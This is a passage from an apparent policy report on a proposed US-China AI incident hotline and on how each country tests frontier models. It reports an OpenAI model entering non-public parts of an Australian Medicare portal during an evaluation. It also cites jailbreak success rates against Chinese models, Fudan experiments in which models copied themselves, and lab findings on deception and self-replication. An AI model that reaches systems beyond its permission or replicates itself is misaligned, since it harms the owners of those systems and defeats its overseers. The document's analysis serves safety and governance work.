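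The closest thing to an official threshold is Bessent's remark about incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was speaking of "serious incidents", which might include a hospital accident with no bearing on national security. If the phrase "its models" limits the channel to the sender's own models, it also excludes those from third countries. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined such a case, in which China learns that a laboratory in a third state has a system that is buying up resources on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because once criminals elsewhere have downloaded and altered a model, it isn't clear whose it is.

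Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a slow loss of accuracy. The definition fits badly with one of their own examples, the theft of a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) by a non-state group. Stolen weights endanger nobody until someone uses them, and a warning is much less useful by then.

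Other fields leave less of such decisions to judgement. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments must always report smallpox and new types of human influenza, however few the cases. The European Union's rules for financial firms set numerical thresholds for reporting computer failures and add together incidents that share a cause. A list of AI incidents that governments must always report could include the theft of model weights and any model entering another country's government networks without permission. Adding incidents together would help when one model does damage in many places but no single case looks serious.

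Several analysts want the governments to settle definitions before anything else. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would give a standing body four functions, starting with shared definitions, followed by routine exchange of information, notification procedures and review after an incident. The governments could probably agree on a short list of examples faster than on a general definition, and an official on duty could use the list immediately.

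### The message and the answer

No common message format exists yet. Elmgren and Koh would build one from existing work, including the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The European Commission has drafted a template for reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

Forms like these mostly serve regulators and researchers who study an incident afterwards. An emergency message could be much shorter. The receiver needs to know what the model is doing, which systems it has reached, whether it is still running and whom to call. The sender should also state how sure it is. Some incident databases already include confidence labels for claims about causes, and these would matter even more in a first message, when nobody knows much.

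The only published deadline for a warning is "promptly." According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Defense Telephone Link, an existing line between the two militaries, require 48 hours' notice. A model that copies itself from server to server could do most of its damage in that time.

Neither government has explained how the receiver would check that a message is genuine. A forged warning could send security staff to the wrong network, and AI has made an official's voice easy to imitate. Well-known remedies are a dedicated encrypted line, codes exchanged in advance, regular test messages, and people at each end who know one another.

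The published texts also don't require either government to answer a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. A promise to acknowledge every message within an hour would be a small commitment, since the reply need only confirm that the message arrived and that someone is looking into it. Even that would go beyond the Elmgren and Koh design, which is entirely voluntary.

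### Why some earlier lines worked

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after learning in the Cuban missile crisis how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been handing its telegrams to a messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that the staff "could only pray" the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. Ruhl, who tells the story, notes that leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

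The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but came with no rules on when to use it. The accidents agreement of 1971 added some. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. It also covered warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl proposed an AI version that could include notice of major training runs and of new military AI systems. Incident notification would suit the new channel well. Notice of training runs is a much larger request, because it would reveal to a rival what a company is about to build.

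In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Their permanent staff exchanged the notices that arms control agreements required, so they handled messages in quiet times as well as tense ones. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center on the same pattern, with a deputy from CAISI.

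The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. The governments have had a hotline since 1998. American calls on it went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2001 after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Defense Telephone Link dates from 2008, but China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

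The military line has helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack and reportedly used the line to reassure it. General Mark Milley allegedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Ruhl cautions that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines. The public record may therefore understate their value, since an unanswered call is more likely to become news than a misunderstanding that two officers cleared up.

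Still, nothing suggests that the equipment failed in any of these cases. Elmgren and Koh blame politics, and they want civilian agencies to run the AI line because they think military institutions are especially sensitive to it. That may help less than they hope, because the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 was not the military one, and they admit that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

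Their other recommendation, regular non-emergency messages, looks more promising. If technicians write to each other every week, somebody has to decide to stop, and the other side will notice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, favour the same remedy in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), whose full title adds that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

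Godek and Elmgren draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a decades-old arrangement under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Politics still interrupted this one when Beijing cancelled its meetings for a time after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### The Medicare portal

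In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

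Going by the months alone, the delay was between 63 days (30 June to 1 September) and 121 days (1 June to 30 September). Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach and the rest before anyone told Canberra, so a line between governments would not have shortened either part.

If the portal had been Chinese and the channel had already existed, the channel would have helped only once Washington knew of the breach. If OpenAI had told American officials in September, they could have informed Beijing within hours, but the news would still have been two to four months old. Australia waited that long even though it is a close American ally with every ordinary means of reaching Washington. To shorten the delay, the United States would need to require companies to report such intrusions within days.

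Even a prompt report might not have produced a warning. The table applies the possible thresholds to the Medicare case and to two imagined ones.

| Threshold | Intrusion like the Medicare case | Criminals steal a frontier model's weights | AI attacks power grids in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could threaten national security (Bessent, September) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incident involving the sender's own models (Bessent, November) | Probably | Yes | Only if the model is the sender's |
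| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Always-notify list with stolen weights and entry into foreign government networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the grids run on government networks |

An American official who followed the Elmgren and Koh definition would probably have sent nothing, since nobody was in danger. But Beijing would have taken an American AI inside a government health system seriously, and it would have been angrier still to learn months later that Washington had known. A threshold based only on physical harm does not account for how serious an incident looks to the affected government.

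The channel might have made more difference if Chinese security staff had found the intruder themselves. They would have seen an intrusion from American computers. Each government already accuses the other of hacking, and the staff would have had no easy way to tell a company's runaway test from an intelligence operation. They could have used the line to ask. An American duty officer would then have had to find out from OpenAI whether one of its models was responsible. If the company confirmed it, shut the model down and supplied log entries that matched the Chinese ones, Beijing would have had less reason to retaliate. But Bessent has spoken only of alerts, and neither government has said whether the line would also carry questions.

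### Objections to sending a warning

A rival can learn something useful about the sender's models or weaknesses from a warning. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Elmgren and Koh would likewise exclude intelligence from the channel. Withholding such information should work when the flaw is in the receiver's own system. Telling Beijing how a model got into a Chinese portal reveals fairly little beyond the model's ability to do it.

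It works less well when a model has found a flaw in software that both countries use. The details that would let Chinese engineers protect their machines would also let Chinese hackers attack American ones until everyone had installed a fix. The sender would probably name the product but withhold the method, or wait for the fix before sending a warning. The objection is valid for flaws of this kind, and a message template won't resolve it.

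A warning can also be wrong. Engineers may misread their logs in the first hours, or a government may raise a false alarm on purpose to see how the other reacts, though doing so would make its later warnings less credible. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the mechanism does not need strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. Regular contact would also help, since officials who have exchanged many routine messages could more easily notice an unusual one.

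The hardest case is a government that attacks and then blames a runaway model. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about responsibility off the channel and send incidents that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state elsewhere. But in the first hours, when officials would most need this rule, they may not know who is responsible and so could not always apply it.

The receiver would not have to believe the excuse, though. It could compare the dated statement with its own logs, and the reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose holding after each incident would be a natural place to do that. The excuse also has a drawback for the attacker, who has to admit which country the attack came from, something state hackers normally take some trouble to hide.

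Some American sceptics of AI agreements do not object to a crisis channel. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that such channels would not constrain American AI development, and it warns only against letting the talks move toward enforceable limits. Elmgren and Koh worry more that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things.

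There is some evidence that they do. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren chose loss of control as their subject when they travelled to China about two weeks before the May summit (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification mechanism, but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

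## How each country tests AI models today

American companies can release even their most powerful models without federal approval, while Chinese companies must register a chatbot and submit test results before offering it to the public in China. China's compulsory tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers, including on politics and history, whereas American government testers mostly check whether a model can break into computers or help someone build a weapon.

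### An American model on its way to release

In the United States, general guidance on AI risk comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under the framework, an organisation should decide who is responsible for risk (govern), work out where the system will run and whom it could harm (map), test it (measure) and act on the results (manage). A companion document from 2024 lists twelve risks of generative AI, including easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both documents are voluntary, and neither has a pass mark, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

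Government testing is mainly CAISI's job. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed the office in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the year before. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, about a week before Trump flew to Beijing, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as covering evaluations before release and other research. (By late November NIST was calling the office CAISSI, apparently to fit in the president's "super intelligence", but most of its work carries the older name.)

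Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. This matters because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the program.

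*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, added a second route, which deals only with hacking. A developer can ask the government whether its unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks). If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government choose together. The public may not get the model until well after those partners do.

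The order says that nothing in this section authorises a licence or permit requirement for new models. It also puts the Treasury secretary first among the three officials who must design the scheme, with the heads of the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. That makes Bessent's lead in the talks with Beijing seem a little less surprising, although the NSA still makes the technical judgement.

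Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. A lawsuit over the secrecy followed, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

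There are decent reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since developers could train a model on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. But those reasons don't justify having one agency do everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and rules on which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The government would still make the decision.

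On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and Nvidia, which publish open-weight models, are not among the five companies in the CAISI announcements of 2024 and May 2026. The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to implement the accord. Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

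After these steps, the company itself decides when to release the model. Bills in Congress would change that, but none has become law. Still, the government has somewhat more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that expects similar controls has a good reason to let officials test its model early.

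### A Chinese model on its way to the public

China's basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot, needs a security assessment and must register with the internet regulator. The rules do not apply to research or to services not offered to the public in China. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

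The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which passes the file to Beijing. Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they were asking companies' models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi.

Models are tested against GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard that TC260 drafted and that took effect in November 2025. It follows a document that the committee issued in February 2024. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to be registered. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, and the second covers discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and services that need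 unusual accuracy, such as medical advice.

The company writes the test questions and runs the test:

- It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more that covers all 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

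The last test is there because the easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe is to have it refuse every question about politics. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so the model has to give acceptable answers on all of them.

A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be a reasonable limit for offensive remarks, where the harm depends roughly on how often they appear, but it would be a bad one for questions about nerve agents, where a single useful answer to the wrong person could cause serious harm.

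In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this. AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, also warns that people could lose control of advanced systems and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It would grade risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it, but it is only guidance and sets no pass rates. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks. Regulators could use it as a basis for rules on frontier models, but it does not set such rules itself.

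The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how much the companies still decide for themselves. On 14 August its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who could not recall another Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. If the researcher is right, the delay was the company's idea rather than a routine step in the Chinese system.

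Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model, Baptista and Chen reported. Registration doesn't solve this problem either, because it applies to services offered in China and apparently not to weights that someone abroad downloads and runs.

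### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI needs an agreement to test an unreleased American model, but it can download a Chinese open-weight model like anyone else. Its results on Chinese models therefore tend to come after release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July, 22 days later.

The series began in September 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled American investors that January. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to i-HLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round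 a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese government narratives.

Later evaluations found a narrower gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that in November 2025 CAISI judged the model, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The cost advantage had also shifted to the Chinese side. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

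CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The testers downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

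| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
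| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind on long practical tasks, although a reader who saw only the first two rows of the table would conclude that China had caught up. How a government describes the gap therefore depends largely on the choice of test. PortBench is the only benchmark in the table that CAISI keeps private, so no developer can have trained on its questions. Smaller choices also affect the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends.

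GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which state no malicious intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, so a high score doesn't show that the model would be useful to a terrorist.

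Two stronger models followed over the summer. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers had let the model in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks, NIST reported.

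On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic then ran its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in arguing that open release is dangerous. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the experiment, whereas only a few companies and agencies could do so with Mythos.

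### Chinese objections

Chinese officials have objected more to what the United States and its allies do with such findings than to the measurements themselves. When several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, the Foreign Ministry complained that those governments were overstretching the concept of national security and politicising technology. In aisafetychina's translation, Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned in May against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange as threats. Z.ai used security as an argument for its own model, according to Baptista and Chen, presenting GLM-5.3 as a way to give small security teams and open-source developers defensive tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control.

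The complaint about politics has some merit. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and a neutral laboratory would not introduce its findings that way. NIST's list of the office's publications since it became CAISI also includes several assessments of Chinese models, but apparently none devoted to an American one. These reports use American models as the standard of comparison. If CAISI has found embarrassing weaknesses in an unreleased American model, the public would probably not know.

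The safeguard tests are also open to a fair technical objection, because the American models ran with the filters their companies put around the public product, while GLM-5.2 ran as bare weights on CAISI's machines. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's own online service might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. A company choosing between two online services should want both tested with their filters on. But a government worried about criminals should test the bare weights, because criminals would run them that way. Even that test may make the model look safer than it is, since CAISI did not try to remove its trained refusals.

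None of this accounts for the gap on PortBench or the lack of refusals on the ten hacking tasks. A Chinese laboratory that doubts the ExploitBench or CTF-Archive results can rerun the tests, because both benchmarks and GLM-5.2's weights are public.

### What Chinese laboratories test

Chinese researchers also test for the dangers that worry CAISI, but mostly outside the registration system. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The underlying framework, which the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and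 a red line that no developer should cross.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. The hacking result is now out of date. Mythos appeared nine months later, and Z.ai's own warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that this model would cross the yellow line.

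In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that AI had crossed a red line by replicating itself. They had given two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a later study, the researchers reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

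Seven months after the first Fudan paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models safely below the yellow line for the same risk. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed. It is much easier for a model to copy itself on a machine where it already has the tools and permissions than to escape from a guarded data centre. But an official who read only the headlines would think two respected Shanghai laboratories disagreed about whether a red line had been crossed. If Washington and Beijing each promised to report any model capable of "self-replication", different tests could cause the same confusion.

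### Which tests already overlap

The table sets the two systems side by side as far as published documents show.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; the June 2026 order authorises no licensing | Registration compulsory for public services; Framework 2.0 is guidance |
| Who tests | The company; CAISI under agreements; the NSA for hacking | The company, with checks by the internet regulator; separate research by laboratories |
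| Political content | No compulsory test; CAISI measured censorship in DeepSeek's models | Central to the compulsory test |
| Hacking | The main subject of government tests | Laboratory research and companies' own tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI tests whether models answer sensitive questions | Named in Framework 2.0; laboratory research |
| Loss of control | Little in CAISI's published reports on models | Named in Framework 2.0; laboratories test self-replication and deception |
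| Publication | Detailed reports on Chinese models, few on American ones; NSA benchmark classified | Register of services public, test results not; laboratories publish papers |
| Open-weight models | CAISI tests them after release | Registration covers the service, apparently not the weights |

The Chinese work closest to CAISI's is done at Shanghai AI Laboratory, not at the regulator. CAISI and the laboratory both measure hacking ability with practical tasks and assess how far a model would help with biological weapons. This would make it awkward for Bessent to share testing methods in talks between governments, because the Chinese regulator's main test covers something else, and the laboratories with comparable tests have no power to order companies to do anything.

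The two governments' aims are incompatible on political content. If a user asks about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, a refusal would help a model pass the Chinese test, but CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation would have counted it as censorship. Better measurement cannot settle this conflict, because the two governments want opposite results. They can leave the subject out, and CAISI may already have begun to do so. Its report on GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, hacking, hijacking of AI agents and safeguards, but none on censorship.

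Some of the Chinese method would be useful without the politics. The standard counts needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, and CAISI could do the same in a biology test, since a model that refuses every question about viruses is no help to a doctor. The test would need more questions than CAISI's hacking safeguard test, which has 30, so one answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. A Chinese company must draw at least 300 questions for its refusal test. CAISI could not adopt the 95% pass mark, because on weapons questions it would allow 15 dangerous answers in 300.

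American testing methods are also becoming easier for outsiders to use. In July NIST opened a platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on how to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A typical uplift study gives the same task to two groups, only one of which may use the model. Anyone can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, and a Chinese laboratory could follow its methods without an agreement between the governments. The NSA's benchmark, however, is classified, so Beijing will presumably never see it.

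Loss of control is the one area where the Chinese side has more public work. Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory have published tests of self-replication, and Framework 2.0 lists loss of control as a risk. American companies also run tests for loss of control, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes none. CAISI has recently published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's model got into the Australian Medicare portal.

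## A shared testing standard: how it could be built and checked

So far Washington has offered Beijing an exchange of advice on testing, which is much less than a shared standard. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to trade "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, The Straits Times reported. Laboratories can change or ignore best practices, and nobody checks whether they follow them. An assurance standard would require both sides to provide the same evidence and undergo the same checks.

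The governments could move from advice to a standard in stages and stop at any stage. The table lists five levels of sharing, starting with the least demanding for either side.

| Level | What each side puts in | What comes out | What could leak | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Definitions of risks and tests | A glossary in English and Chinese | Almost nothing | Officials use one word for two different tests |
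| Exchanged test methods | Procedures, scoring rules, lessons from tests that went wrong | Better tests in both countries | Ways to get more out of a model; attack techniques | Each side keeps its best methods to itself |
| Parallel tests of one model | Testers, computers and an agreed procedure | Two scores for the same model | How skilled the testers are | Different settings, or too few tasks, produce a gap that has nothing to do with the model |
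| Exchanged results | Reports on each country's own models | Evidence about models the other side cannot run | Abilities and weaknesses of unreleased models | A government sends only flattering results, or a company tests one version and releases another |
| Mutual recognition | Approved laboratories, pass marks, a right to inspect | One test that counts in both countries | Whatever inspectors see | A government refuses a result it dislikes |

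### Agreeing on words

American and Chinese officials already share much of their vocabulary, at least in writing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents collected in April 2024. It sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed, then graded how closely the two countries' views matched. The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and adversarial testing. There was little overlap on privacy and liability.

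The moderate grade for evaluations obscures a difference that matters to testers. Both governments wanted standardised tests before and after release. But American officials treated help with chemical weapons as a question of capability, meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already find online. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

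A model could pass a test for forbidden content and still help a competent criminal by answering a series of routine questions about laboratory equipment. As with self-replication, two officials could agree to "test for chemical risks" and have different tests in mind. A useful glossary would therefore include a sample task and a scoring rule for every term.

The comparison is now out of date. Much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. China's TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its 2024 document and dropped them from a later draft, but Framework 2.0 names them again. The two countries are probably closer on these weapons now than the grades suggest, though nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

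Part of the glossary already exists. In 2022, SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 22989, a voluntary standard that defines a set of AI terms. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, China is a full member, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018.

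The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes an AI management system. To be certified, an organisation has to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct what goes wrong, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The certificate covers the organisation, and the standard contains no hacking test or pass mark for a model. Two companies could therefore both hold certificates even if only one of their models helped hackers break into a bank's network. The records are still useful because another government cannot rely on a company's test results unless the company can show which version of the model it tested.

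Siddiqui and colleagues recommend holding technical standards talks through ISO or a new forum and limiting them to ordinary product safety, such as reliability. They would leave national security risks to the government dialogue. This division seems sensible, but it gives Bessent and He the harder issues, with fewer engineers taking part in their talks.

### Exchanging methods without teaching too much

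Rivals have sometimes given each other safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, where they try to identify AI safety research that is similarly easy to share.

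They consider four dangers. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant something harmful in a shared system. They then apply these to four areas of research:

- **Verification mechanisms**, which confirm or refute a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. These look relatively safe to work on together, because the research mostly concerns ways to check claims rather than ways to build better models.
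- **Protocols**, or written procedures and best practices. These also look relatively safe, since they mostly record what both sides know already.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared software and computers. A partner could use it for other purposes or hide a flaw in it.
- **Evaluations**, which can involve weapons knowledge, attack methods and access to models.

Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations to be harder, though they don't rule it out. Bessent's "best practices for evaluating" include both easier and harder areas for cooperation, because a rule about how to write up a test is a protocol, while the test itself may be sensitive.

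Elicitation, the use of techniques that bring out the best a model can do, is a good example of the problem. Testers need it because careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A technique that an American tester shares with a Chinese colleague to improve a test might therefore also improve the next Chinese model. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

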